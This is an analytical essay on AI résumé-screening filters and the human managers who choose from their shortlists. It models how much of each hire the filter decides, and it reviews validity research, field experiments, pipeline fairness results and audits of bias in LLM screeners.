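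For the shortlist, this would mean that an employer tests whether managers find and correct the filter's mistakes before calling them its overseers. The employer could plant strong applications among the rejections and see whether any manager retrieves them. If none did, the employer might still have good reasons to use the filter, but it could not cite the managers as protection against wrongful rejections.

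Green wrote about government, and public approval would be hard to apply to a private company filling a single job. His standard is also stricter than the one most employers hold their existing methods to, since few can show that a tired recruiter reading 200 applications catches her own mistakes. Sterz and colleagues offer more positive evidence, citing cases in which operators noticed errors by automated systems, but an employer would still need evidence that its managers notice what a shortlist leaves out.

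### Where the three positions part

Much of the disagreement is about things researchers can measure, such as how much the manager's choice adds. If a random pick from the five would do nearly as well, the claim that she decides the outcome is weak, even though nobody gets hired without her. If her interviews account for most of the gain in hire quality, critics have a strong case about the treatment of the 195 applicants the AI left out, but a weaker one about the quality of the hire.

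Another question is whether she can compensate for a biased filter by choosing differently among the people it passes. The defenders' case requires that she can, at least some of the time. Critics reply that she can't choose someone the filter has removed. On the conditional view, the answer depends on who remains on the list and whether she can add to it. All three positions also depend on whether she judges the five for herself, because the benefit of combining two opinions disappears if she adopts the filter's.

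The two sides disagree more sharply about what to do with the rejected applications. A defender who cares only about good hires may see no reason to look at them. For someone who accepts the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, reviewing some of the rejected applications may make a nominal overseer effective, provided she can act on what she finds. The case for reviewing them is stronger if the filter might have aims of its own, because its omissions might not be random mistakes.

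Measurement won't settle whom oversight should serve. Suppose a filter made no mistakes and always passed the five best applicants. The employer would have no complaint, and on the conditional view there would be no wrongful rejections to prevent. The applicant ranked 140th could still object that no human considered her before the employer rejected her.

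## How much of the outcome the filter settles

How much the manager's choice adds depends on how well she and the filter each judge applicants, and on how many people the filter lets through. Personnel psychologists calculate this with a model called two-stage selection. The model measures how good the hire is on average, which matters more to most employers than how often two judges find the single best option, the measure Donahue and colleagues used.

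### Two stages, 200 applicants

In a simple model, each applicant has a quality, *Q*, such as how well they would be doing the job after a year. Quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so an applicant at 0 is average and one at 1 is better than about 84% of the pool.

Nobody observes *Q* directly. The filter gives every applicant a score, *F*, and the manager gives anyone she interviews a rating, *H*:

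*F* = 0.4*Q* + 0.917*e*₁

*H* = 0.4*Q* + 0.917*e*₂

The errors *e*₁ and *e*₂ also have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are independent of quality and of each other. The factor 0.917 is √(1 − 0.4²), which gives *F* and *H* a standard deviation of 1. Both correlate 0.4 with quality, so the filter and the manager have the same validity. The filter shortlists the five candidates with the highest scores, and the manager hires the one she rates highest, without looking at the filter's scores.

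The five highest of 200 scores average about 2.30. With a validity of 0.4, people who score 2.30 have an average quality of 0.4 × 2.30, or 0.92. The manager would get that quality on average by picking one of the five at random.

She does better by interviewing them. The highest of five ratings is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean of the list, and each standard deviation in her ratings corresponds to about 0.35 in quality. (It would be 0.40 in the whole pool, but the filter has already removed some of the differences she could have noticed.) Her choice therefore adds about 0.40 to the hire's quality, bringing it to 1.32. A hire at that level is better than about 91% of the pool.

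The *filter's share* is the fraction of this gain that would remain if the manager drew at random from the shortlist. Using figures to three decimal places, it is 0.918 / 1.322, or about 69%.

The filter's share falls slightly, to 65%, if the manager's contribution is counted first. Choosing from five random applicants, she would gain 0.4 × 1.16, or about 0.47. Replacing those applicants with the filter's shortlist adds the remaining 0.86.

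An employer deciding whether to keep the manager needs to compare her pick with the filter's first choice, whom it would hire without her, rather than with a random name from the list. The highest of 200 scores averages 2.75, so the filter's first choice has an average quality of 1.10. The manager's interviews raise this by 0.22, which is about a sixth of the total gain.

### Who reaches the list

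The best of the 200 applicants has a quality of about 2.75, so her score averages only 1.10. She needs about 2.0 to reach the top five, which happens only when the filter's error strongly favours her, about 17% of the time. The manager then has to prefer her to the other four, so she gets the job only about 7% of the time. Even a filter with a validity of 0.6 would shortlist her only about a third of the time.

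The manager's own favourite, the person she would hire if she had time to interview all 200 people, makes the shortlist less often. The filter includes that person about 6% of the time, compared with 2.5% if it chose at random. So the manager hires somebody else in about 94 cases out of 100.

Critics could reasonably say that a shortlist that changes the hire 94% of the time has taken the decision away from her. But her hires also average 0.22 higher with the shortlist than the 1.10 they would average from the whole pool. Both results follow from the assumption that the filter often disagrees with her, which is why it adds information and why it usually removes the person she would have chosen.

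### Longer and shorter lists

The employer can change this balance through the length of the list:

| People on the list | Average quality of the hire | Filter's share | Best applicant is on the list | Manager's favourite is on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 100% | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 1.32 | 69% | 17% | 6% |
| 14 | 1.36 | 56% | 34% | 15% |
| 50 | 1.30 | 39% | 68% | 41% |
| 200 | 1.10 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

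The quality of the hire peaks with a shortlist of around 14 people and changes little on either side. A shortlist of one and a list of all 200 give equally good hires, because the filter and the manager are equally good judges and only one of them chooses in each case. Lists that are too long lower quality because the manager ignores the filter's scores, which wastes the information in them. If she interviewed all 200 and averaged her ratings with those scores, the hire would average 1.44. A shortlist of five achieves about 92% of that with a fortieth of the interviews.

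Lists of 5 and 50 produce almost equally good hires, but the filter's share of the decision is 69% with 5 candidates and 39% with 50. An employer that looks only at the quality of its hires has no reason to prefer either list. But fifty interviews cost ten times as much as five, so it will probably choose the short list and unintentionally give the filter more of the decision. The model also makes the long list look better than it is, because it assumes that the interviewer judges the fiftieth person as carefully as the first.

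A filter can also pick the wrong people for an interviewer to see. According to the University of Florida (2024), screening algorithms select applicants as though hiring them directly, while the hiring manager only wants promising people to interview. Suppose one of two places on a shortlist goes to an applicant whose quality is certain to be 1.0. The other could go to a second applicant who is certain to be 1.0, or to one who is equally likely to be 0 or 1.8. The risky applicant averages only 0.9, so a filter that ranks people by expected quality leaves him out. But if an interview reveals his quality, the manager hires him if it is 1.8 and the safe applicant if it is 0, for an average of 1.4, compared with 1.0 from a list of two safe applicants.

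### Better and worse judges

The next table keeps the list at five and varies both validities. Each cell gives the average quality of the hire and the filter's share.

| Filter's validity | Manager's validity 0.2 | Manager's validity 0.4 | Manager's validity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 (67%) | 0.91 (50%) | 1.14 (40%) |
| 0.4 | 1.12 (82%) | 1.32 (69%) | 1.53 (60%) |
| 0.6 | 1.54 (90%) | 1.70 (81%) | 1.88 (73%) |

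The filter has an advantage in every row and column because it chooses among 200 people, while the manager chooses among five. She needs about twice the filter's validity to bring its share down to half. She also contributes less when the filter is better, because the people it shortlists are more alike. If her validity is 0.4, she adds 0.45 to the result of a poor filter and 0.33 to that of a good one.

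In the bottom left cell, the manager makes the result worse. Hiring the top-ranked candidate from a filter with a validity of 0.6 would give a result of 1.65, but a manager with a validity of 0.2 who picks from the filter's top five lowers it to 1.54.

The filter's share measures how much the filter contributed to the quality of the hire, which differs from how much control it had. A filter that deleted 195 applications at random would have a share of zero, because the shortlist would be no better on average than the pool, but it would still prevent the manager from hiring any of those 195 applicants.

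### When the filter has learned from the manager

All of this assumes that the filter's errors are independent of the recruiters' errors. Many employers train filters on records of whom they interviewed or hired, so those filters also learn the recruiters' mistakes.

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial model from their own company, Eightfold, that was trained on hiring data. They used roughly 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs, and counted a candidate as successful after, for instance, an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. The model scored a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best general-purpose large language models (LLMs). This is good evidence that the model predicts what employers will do, but the test didn't measure whether they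 chose well.

If the filter and the manager both keep a validity of 0.4 but their errors correlate at 0.5, the average quality of the hire falls from 1.32 to about 1.19, and the filter's share rises to 77%. If their errors are identical, she always picks the filter's first choice, and average quality falls to 1.10. Removing her would then change nothing, but the formula gives the filter a share of only 84% because her pick still beats a random draw from the list.

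A filter might instead only imitate her, with scores that correlate 0.8 with her ratings and contain no other information about quality. Its validity is then 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. Her favourite from the whole pool reaches the list about 60% of the time instead of 6%, and the hire averages 1.04, slightly worse than if she had assessed everyone herself. The shortlist matches her preferences fairly well, but it leaves out the people she would have underrated, so she never has the chance to interview one of them and be surprised. This filter's share is 71%, about the same as the independent filter's, so an employer can't tell from the share alone whether a filter is replacing its manager's judgement or repeating it.

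### Why the filter looks useless from inside the list

A manager who compares the filter's scores with how her shortlisted candidates turn out will probably conclude that the scores mean very little. The cause is *range restriction*, the shrinking of differences, and so of correlations, among items already selected on a score. When selection is on the score itself, the correlation inside the list is

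*r*′ = *r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

where *r* is the validity in the whole pool and *u* is the standard deviation of the scores on the list divided by their standard deviation in the pool. The top five of 200 all have high scores, so *u* is only about 0.34. A validity of 0.40 then appears as 0.40 × 0.34 / 0.93, or about 0.15.

Her ratings still vary widely among the five, so their validity on the list is only slightly lower, at about 0.37. After filling many vacancies, she could truthfully report that her judgement predicts the performance of shortlisted applicants more than twice as well as the software does, even though the two are equally accurate across the whole pool. If the employer then dropped the filter and she interviewed five random applicants, the average quality of her hires would fall from 1.32 to 0.47.

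Psychologists face the same problem when they estimate how well tests and interviews predict job performance, because employers usually have performance records only for the people they hired. Psychologists can use the formula in reverse to estimate what the correlation would have been among all applicants, but they need to know *u*, and often nobody recorded it.

### What validities are realistic

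For two decades the standard reference was a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that such summaries corrected far too much for range restriction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set the old and new estimates side by side, including these:

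| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Background questionnaire, scored from performance data | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

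Their argument depends on how researchers collected the data. In some studies, researchers test applicants and measure their performance later. If the employer hired the half of applicants who scored higher on the test, *u* is 0.60, and correcting for the restriction can raise the validity by as much as 67%. But in about 80% of studies, researchers test current employees, whom the employer hired in some other way. Their test scores vary nearly as much as those of applicants, so the right correction is usually below 10%. Earlier reviewers often applied the large correction from the first kind of study to all studies.

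The choice of corrections can matter a lot. In an earlier review of interview research, Huffcutt and colleagues found an average raw correlation of 0.36 between structured interview ratings and job performance, and corrected it to 0.70. Sackett and colleagues corrected the same raw figure to 0.45.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, and Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, dispute the new estimates. The second paper calls the advice against correcting studies of current staff "sweeping". The critics point to older reviews that found about the same amount of restriction in both kinds of study. For cognitive tests, they put *u* at around 0.70, which is too low to ignore, and they would estimate missing values from national data on applicants instead of assuming no restriction.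 They are surely right that a missing number doesn't show that the effect is small. But Sackett and colleagues also have a point that borrowing the number from a different kind of study can be worse than leaving it out.

Oh and colleagues add that the usual corrections don't directly apply when employers select in several stages, as they increasingly do. A shortlist followed by interviews is one such case.

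The dispute over interview validity makes little difference for structured interviews. With a filter at 0.4 and a list of five, the filter's share is 68% if the manager is at 0.42 and 64% if the manager is at 0.51. The dispute matters more for unstructured interviews, where the filter's share is 71% on the 1998 figure of 0.38 and 83% on the 2022 figure of 0.19. On the 2022 figure, the hire averages 1.11, practically the same as the 1.10 from hiring the filter's first choice. So if that figure is right, a manager who chooses among five people after unstructured interviews adds almost nothing to a good filter.

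These averages hide a lot of variation. Sackett and colleagues' figures imply that the validity of structured interviews falls below 0.18 in about one setting in ten. A structured interview therefore doesn't guarantee that a manager will judge candidates well.

The filter's validity is harder to estimate because Sackett and colleagues had no comparable body of research on AI tools. By analogy with the background questionnaires, a CV filter built on good performance data might reach almost 0.4, and combinations of several conventional methods average 0.47. A filter that mostly counts years of experience would be closer to 0.07. When a structured interview follows this weaker filter, the filter's share of the outcome is only 25%. The manager gets most of the credit because the first stage adds little, and the hire averages only 0.65, about half of what the better filter achieves.

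### How well language models screen CVs

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that most research on LLM screeners examines fairness, and little of it measures whether the screeners choose the better candidate. They also reject agreement with human recruiters as a standard for judging screeners, because recruiters make mistakes too.

They built their own test from 186 real job descriptions. For each job, an LLM wrote a CV that met exactly the required qualifications. It then made a weaker version by removing one, two or three of those qualifications, and a stronger version by adding the same number of preferred ones. In each pair, one candidate had all the other's qualifications and at least one more, so the right answer was known. Nine models compared the pairs and could decline to choose.

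When the candidates differed by three qualifications, the best models were right 98% or 99% of the time. When they differed by one, GPT-5 was right in 83% to 90% of pairs, depending on which LLM had written the CVs, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 87% to 93%. Llama 3.3 70B was right in only 44% to 50%. Small differences are common near the cut-off, where the filter has to separate the fifth applicant from the sixth.

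For a typical model, 93% of the errors were refusals to choose, and 7% were picks of the weaker candidate. A recruiter could review the refused pairs herself, but an employer that asks for a top five forces the model to rank everybody, which turns those refusals into picks of uncertain quality. When two candidates were equally qualified, most models chose one over the other more than 10% of the time, sometimes with an invented reason such as "better formatting".

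These percentages can't be compared directly with the two-stage model's validities. A score with a validity of 0.4 picks the better of two random applicants about 63% of the time, but the 90% figure measures something different. Castleman and colleagues tested whether models detect qualifications, and a model could do that perfectly and still have a modest validity if the qualifications hardly predict performance. The test also used clean, synthetic CVs, and accuracy fell by nine percentage points on average on real ones from Reddit. However, current models probably miss fewer differences, because all nine models tested date from 2025 or earlier and the newer and larger ones generally did better.

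Irrelevant context can also change the scores. In *Signal or Noise?*, Varshney and Ganuthula (2025) had Claude, GPT and Gemini score CVs for jobs at a multinational, jobs at a start-up and jobs with no company named. Average scores differed significantly in four of the eight tests that involved only LLMs.

Privacy International sometimes found large differences between the scores of identical CVs. On Talenteria, copies of one CV for a legal job scored between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10. On Manatal, one copy of a ChatGPT-written CV got 55% and another got 78%, although eight of ten copies of a human-written CV got 28%. Talenteria replied that it had since moved to a newer model and changed its scoring, so its current product may be more consistent.

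Inconsistency makes a filter less valid, because validity is proportional to the square root of reliability, the share of the variation in scores that isn't due to chance. If chance accounts for a fifth of the variation, a validity of 0.45 drops to 0.40, a small loss for the employer. Inconsistency matters more to applicants near the cut-off. The fifth and sixth highest of 200 scores differ by only about 0.08 standard deviations on average, so rerunning even a fairly consistent filter could easily replace someone on a shortlist of five.

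### Experiments that changed the first stage

To measure the filter's share of the outcome directly, an employer would have to hire some people at random from its shortlists. The field experiments so far have changed an early stage of hiring and left the final decision to people.

Awuah and colleagues came closest to testing a filter when they used GPT-4 in screening applicants for teaching posts. *Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence*, a trial registration that appears to describe the same experiment, says that the screeners decided who went on to an in-depth interview. Fully automated screening raised later hiring success by 11 percentage points over human screening, from about 15% to 26%. Giving the human screeners AI advice made no difference, because they disregarded it. Changing who screened the applicants therefore had a large effect on the later stages, as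 the two-stage model predicts. But success here means getting through the rest of the hiring process, and a filter could raise that rate by anticipating the interviewers' tastes.

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran a much larger experiment with a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. Applicants were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided whether to make an offer.

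Applicants whom the AI interviewed got offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for the others. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. This surprised the firm's recruiters, about 60% of whom had expected the AI's interviews to be worse, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

Recruiters rated only their own human-led interviews, so they might have been kinder to people they hadn't met. But if they had lowered their standards, more of the new hires should have left early. Instead, among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to still be in the job after a month. The AI's interviews covered more topics, which probably helped recruiters judge better. In the two-stage model, this would raise the manager's validity and so reduce the filter's share. Jabarian and Henkel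 describe the agents as "information-collection technologies". The AI in their experiment didn't remove anybody, so their results don't support AI shortlists.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied the shortlisting step in two experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the researchers work. The first experiment involved 1,108 applicants for technical jobs, all of whom had completed an AI interview. For a random half of them, recruiters drew up shortlists from CVs and an automated CV score. For the other half, recruiters also saw the AI's report on the interview. Hiring managers then interviewed everyone on the lists without knowing which recruiters had chosen them.

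They passed 46% of the people recruiters picked with the report and 29% of the rest. With only 140 finalists, the true difference could plausibly be from about 1 to 34 percentage points. The recruiters with the report picked people with lower CV scores but stronger demonstrated skills. The final stage was the same for both halves, so the improvement must have come from better shortlists. In this experiment, though, people made the shortlists and the AI only informed their choices. As in the teaching experiment, the researchers don't know how well anyone later did the job.

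In the second experiment, 34,493 people applied for a single type of junior job. Recruiters without the AI interview chose from 8,957 applicants, and recruiters with it chose from 25,536. Each group shortlisted 35 people. Hiring managers passed 12 of those shortlisted without the AI interview and 19 of those shortlisted with it. Chance could explain this difference of seven people, or 20 percentage points, and the larger pool might account for up to 4.5 of those points. The CV score was a poor guide in any case, because 12.5% of applicants tied for the maximum, which would be about 1,100 people for 35 places in the smaller pool.

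An AI interview also shrinks the pool before anyone is scored. Only a quarter of the applicants invited to this one completed it, and the two-stage model leaves out that loss because it starts from a fixed 200. The loss matters more to the employer when strong applicants are the ones who drop out. Aka and colleagues cite *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), which found that a recorded, AI-scored interview cut the number of applicants who continued by about 53% and deterred the best qualified most.

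The recruiters in the second experiment could have shortlisted any of their 25,536 applicants, but they didn't consider the 19,133 who never finished the AI interview. They concentrated on the 287 whom the software had marked as passing, about 1% of the pool, although the mark was only advice.

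## Whether the human can undo a biased filter

In the two-stage model, the filter's errors fell equally on all applicants. A biased filter wrongly rejects people from one group more often, and employers may expect the manager to correct this when she makes the final choice. Her chances of doing so depend on how large the bias is and how many people reach her.

### Two equal groups and a biased score

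Suppose the 200 applicants come from two groups of 100, and quality follows the same bell curve in both. The filter and the manager each have a validity of 0.4, and their errors are independent. Before picking the top five, the filter deducts a fixed amount from every score in one group. The manager has no bias and hires the person she rates highest of the five.

| Deduction (standard deviations) | Disfavoured group's share of places | Lists with none of its members | Its share of jobs | Largest share the manager could give it |
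|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 5% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 26% | 25% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 8% | 67% | 9% | 33% |

A deduction of 0.5 lowers an average applicant to the 31st percentile of the favoured group. The effect is greater near the top, where high scores quickly become rare. An applicant in the favoured group needs a score of roughly 1.77 to make the list, and about 3.8 of that group's 100 applicants reach it. An applicant in the other group needs 2.27 before the deduction, which only about 1.2 of 100 reach.

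An impartial manager corrects this bias only slightly. The filter holds the disfavoured group to a higher standard, so its members who make the shortlist are a little better on average, and she picks them slightly more often. With a deduction of 0.5, the group gets 24% of the shortlist places and 25% of the jobs. Even a manager who could see everyone's quality perfectly would give it only about 28% of the jobs.

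To do more, she has to favour the group deliberately. With a deduction of 0.5, the two groups would get equal numbers of jobs if she hired from the disfavoured one in about two thirds of the lists that include any of its members. That is twice as often as an impartial manager would. With a deduction of 1.0, she cannot equalise the numbers, because two thirds of the lists contain nobody from the group. Even if she chose from it whenever she could, it would get only a third of the jobs.

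This counter-bias would often leave her with one or two candidates to choose from instead of five, which wastes much of what she learns from the interviews. US employers can't simply order her to do this, because employment law prohibits hiring quotas, as Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*. She would also need to know which group the filter disfavours and by how much. She can't learn much from a single list with no members of that group, because an unbiased filter produces such a list 3% of the time. Some managers will instead favour the same group as the filter, since people often copy a biased recommendation.

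A longer shortlist lets a manager correct the filter's bias but doesn't ensure that they will. With a deduction of 1.0, a list of 20 leaves the group out only 6% of the time, so a manager determined to hire from the group could give it up to 94% of the jobs. But the group still has only about 13% of the places on the list, and an impartial manager would give it about 16% of the jobs.

### Why fair stages can make an unfair process

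*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) shows that checking that the filter and the manager are each fair may not be enough to avoid the problem. The paper starts from a definition of fairness called equal opportunity, under which qualified people from each group have the same chance of passing.

If both stages use the same definition of "qualified", a group's advantages and disadvantages at each stage multiply. Bower and colleagues imagine 100 applicants, 90 from a majority and 10 from a minority, with 20 interviews and two jobs. If the first stage passes qualified minority applicants at a third of the majority's rate, an average of 0.71 qualified minority applicants get an interview. A second stage that favours them three to one cancels this out, and the minority gets an average of 0.2 jobs out of two, which matches its 10% share of the pool.

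In nearly half of such rounds, nobody from the minority would get an interview, so the second stage would have to make up for them in the other rounds. Bower and colleagues also warn that a second stage "cannot necessarily rectify" an unfair first one, and conclude that employers need to get the first stage right.

However, the two stages often define a qualified candidate differently. The filter selects for good CVs, while the manager selects for people who can do the job. Suppose two groups each have ten people who could do the job, but nine have good CVs in one group and only five in the other, perhaps because nobody showed the rest how to write one. If the filter passes every good CV and the manager accepts every capable person she meets, each is fair by its own standard, but together they accept 90% of the capable people in one group and 50% in the other. The manager can't detect this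 gap from her interviews, because she treats everyone she meets equally.

In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) study a different standard, under which similar people should have similar chances. They prove that a two-stage process can be arbitrarily unfair even when each stage meets this standard, because an applicant's chances depend on who else goes forward.

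Their examples involve a company that hires teams and later promotes one person from each. In one, Alice and Frank both have a qualification score of 0.8. Alice has an equally good colleague on her team, so her chance of promotion is 35%. Frank doesn't, so his is 57%. George, on Frank's team, scores only 0.6 but has a 36% chance, slightly better than Alice's. If the company always put minority members on teams with stronger majority colleagues, it could hire minority and majority candidates at equal rates and still promote very few of the minority.

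The same could happen with shortlists. A recruitment agency that fills many vacancies could shortlist two groups equally often but usually list one group's members beside stronger rivals. Neither an audit of how often each group was shortlisted nor an audit of the manager's choices within each list would reveal the problem. This could also happen without malice. In one of Dwork and colleagues' examples, a company puts talented minority employees on the same team so that they can support each other, which leaves them competing for the same promotion.

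Their solution is to design the first stage so that similar people have similar chances of facing each kind of competition. The manager can then decide in a range of ways without making the process unfair. This makes whoever builds the filter responsible, which seems right, since the manager may not know how the filter formed the list.

### Reserving a place on the list

Some employers reserve a place on the shortlist for someone from an underrepresented group. Americans call this the Rooney Rule, after a 2002 policy that required National Football League teams to interview at least one minority candidate for head coach. Critics worry that the rule brings in weaker candidates. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out the conditions under which it does.

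In their model, a committee picks *k* finalists from *n* majority applicants and *αn* minority applicants. Potential has the same distribution in both groups, but the committee divides every minority applicant's potential by a bias factor, *β*. If no minority applicant makes the list, the rule replaces the lowest-ranked finalist with the best minority applicant. This replacement raises the finalists' average potential if the bias is large enough and lowers it if the committee's ranking was mostly right.

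The potentials follow a power law, in which a few people are far better than the rest. The chance that someone's potential exceeds *t* is *t*^−(1+*δ*), and a smaller *δ* means that the best people stand out more. In the extreme case, the committee ranks every majority applicant above every minority one. With two finalists, the rule then improves the list if

*α* > (*δ* / (1 + *δ*))^(1+*δ*)

If *δ* is 1, the right-hand side is 0.25, so the rule helps whenever the minority is more than a quarter of the majority's size. The best majority applicant is a finalist either way, so the rule only replaces the second-best majority applicant with the best minority one. With *δ* at 1, the second-best majority applicant and the best applicant from a minority a quarter of the majority's size are each worth, on average, half as much as the best majority applicant.

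List length matters too. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if reserving a place helps on a short list, it also helps on a slightly longer one, because the finalist the employer gives up on the longer list is ranked lower. They also give a formula for how often the swap brings in the better candidate. For a list of five under the extreme bias, the result is 97% when the groups are of equal size and about 50% when the minority is 15% of the majority's size.

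The rule would also help in the running example. With a deduction of 1.0, one reserved place raises the disfavoured group's share of places from 8% to 21%. An impartial manager would then give the group just over a fifth of the jobs, which is more than it would get from an ordinary list of 20. When the rule changes a list, the person added has a higher pre-deduction score than the person removed about 96% of the time, or 89% with a deduction of 0.5. If the filter is unbiased, the rule would change only 3% of lists, but each change would replace someone with a lower-scoring person.

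An employer that knows the size of the deduction would do better to add it back to the scores, which would restore equal shares. A reserved place is mainly useful when the employer suspects a bias but can't measure it. Kleinberg and Raghavan study only the choice of finalists, so their results don't show who gets the job.

Reserved places might reduce the selectors' bias over time. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2020) extends the model so that a panel's bias shrinks as it selects people from the group. With the rule, the bias fades at a rate that depends on the length of the shortlist, but without the rule it fades much more slowly, at a rate that depends on the size of the whole pool. This model describes people who learn from the candidates they select, whereas a filter would change only if someone retrained it.

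### How biased current screeners are

Deductions of 0.5 or 1.0 are large. The direction of bias in AI screening has also changed over the years. In the best-known early case, a recruiting tool that Amazon built for internal use learned to penalise CVs containing the word "women's", according to a 2018 news report cited in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that match CVs to jobs and found that they favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

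Later work mostly found smaller gaps, often in the opposite direction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 LLMs pairs of fictitious applicants for about 6,000 real American jobs. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, and the model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered "yes" 2.1 percentage points more often for applicants with typically White names than for those with typically Black names, and it favoured men by 1.9 points. The racial gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points found in a large field experiment on human employers.

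Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names over White names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear racial gap. Most also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no detectable gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training first pushed the models past neutrality and then back towards it, but they did not test this.

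Small gaps of this kind grow when the filter passes fewer applicants. If it passes about half of them, a gap of three points corresponds to a deduction of about 0.075 standard deviations. If it picks five from 200, the same deduction leaves the disfavoured group with 46% of the places, eight points behind the other group. This assumes that the bias is a constant deduction at every level of ability, which Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no answers can't establish.

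Their short prompts may also fail to reveal some bias. Keita and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks added realistic hiring context and found interview rates up to 12 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates, and that simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent these gaps. If about half of candidates pass, a 12-point gap corresponds to a deduction of about 0.3 and would leave the disfavoured group with a third of the places on a list of five.

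The direction of the bias can depend on what the employer asks for. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five mostly older LLMs to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was higher for men, by 1% to 3%. Part of the gap came from adjectives the researchers had deliberately added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, describes scoring in favour of women as widespread, but notes that the wording of the job description may change the direction. Ten LLMs also favoured female managers and older workers in *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which measured agreement with general statements in twelve languages. Agreement with such statements may be a poor predictor of how a model scores CVs.

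*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), one of the most recent audits, tested four LLMs on 210 CVs for 14 roles. It reports little or no bias from names that suggested race, ethnicity or caste, which would leave little for a human to correct. But when a model compared two CVs, their order affected which one it chose. That could become a bias against a group if, for example, the employer submitted CVs in alphabetical order and surnames differed between groups.

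Few audits test whether a sign of someone's identity moves them across the cut-off, which is what matters most for a shortlist. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested this with 100 synthetic candidates for five jobs, adding details that suggested, for instance, a candidate's sex, age or disability. The proportion of candidates who kept their place on the shortlist stayed within the tolerance the researchers had set, but a measure of how far candidates moved in the ranking gave borderline results. The test was small, and at least one borderline result came from the neutral version, so some of the movement may have been noise.

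Noise is a common problem in this research. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of fairness in AI hiring tools and found that 75% of results had no estimate of how much they might vary. They give the example of the American four-fifths rule, which treats a process as suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. Two tools could both average a ratio of 85%, but the more variable one would fall below the threshold more often.

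An applicant's name probably has a small effect on current general-purpose models. This supports the case for the human's final choice as oversight, because a manager with five candidates could fairly easily correct a deduction of 0.1 if she knew about it. But these audits hold qualifications constant and change only the signs of identity. They wouldn't detect a filter that gives too much weight to something one group has less often, such as an unbroken career or a polished CV, as in the example based on Bower and colleagues' argument.

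### What people choose from a rebalanced list

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested whether people pick more women if an algorithm ranks women higher. They had 1,079 online participants act as employers and choose workers for three kinds of job. Each list of candidates came from the freelancing site TaskRabbit and had seven men and three women. Some participants saw the site's own order, which put most of the women near the bottom. Others saw the same people in random order, or in a "fair" order that placed women second, fourth and sixth.

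| Job | Women's share of first choices, site's order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving house | 10% | 22% | 28% |
| Event staffing | 16% | 22% | 29% |
| Shopping | 21% | 25% | 28% |

The fair order brought women close to 30%, their share of the list. Random order produced at least half of that improvement in moving jobs and about half in the other two, so much of the original gap came from the site's ranking. Participants still followed the order when they could see all ten people on one page, so a filter can pass on a bias even when it removes nobody.

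The fair order helped less when the women looked less qualified. In one set, the men had completed many more tasks than the women, and women's share of first choices for moving jobs rose only from 5% to 12%. In another, where the women's records were at least as good as the men's, that share rose from 25% to 61%.

The study also suggests that a minority of people would apply a counter-bias without being asked. Sühr and colleagues read a sample of 100 longer written explanations, and in about 12% of them the participant reported deliberately balanced choices of men and women. Most participants reported ignoring gender altogether, which would make them roughly like the impartial manager in the running example. But they were online workers earning less than a dollar for the task, and real managers may behave differently.

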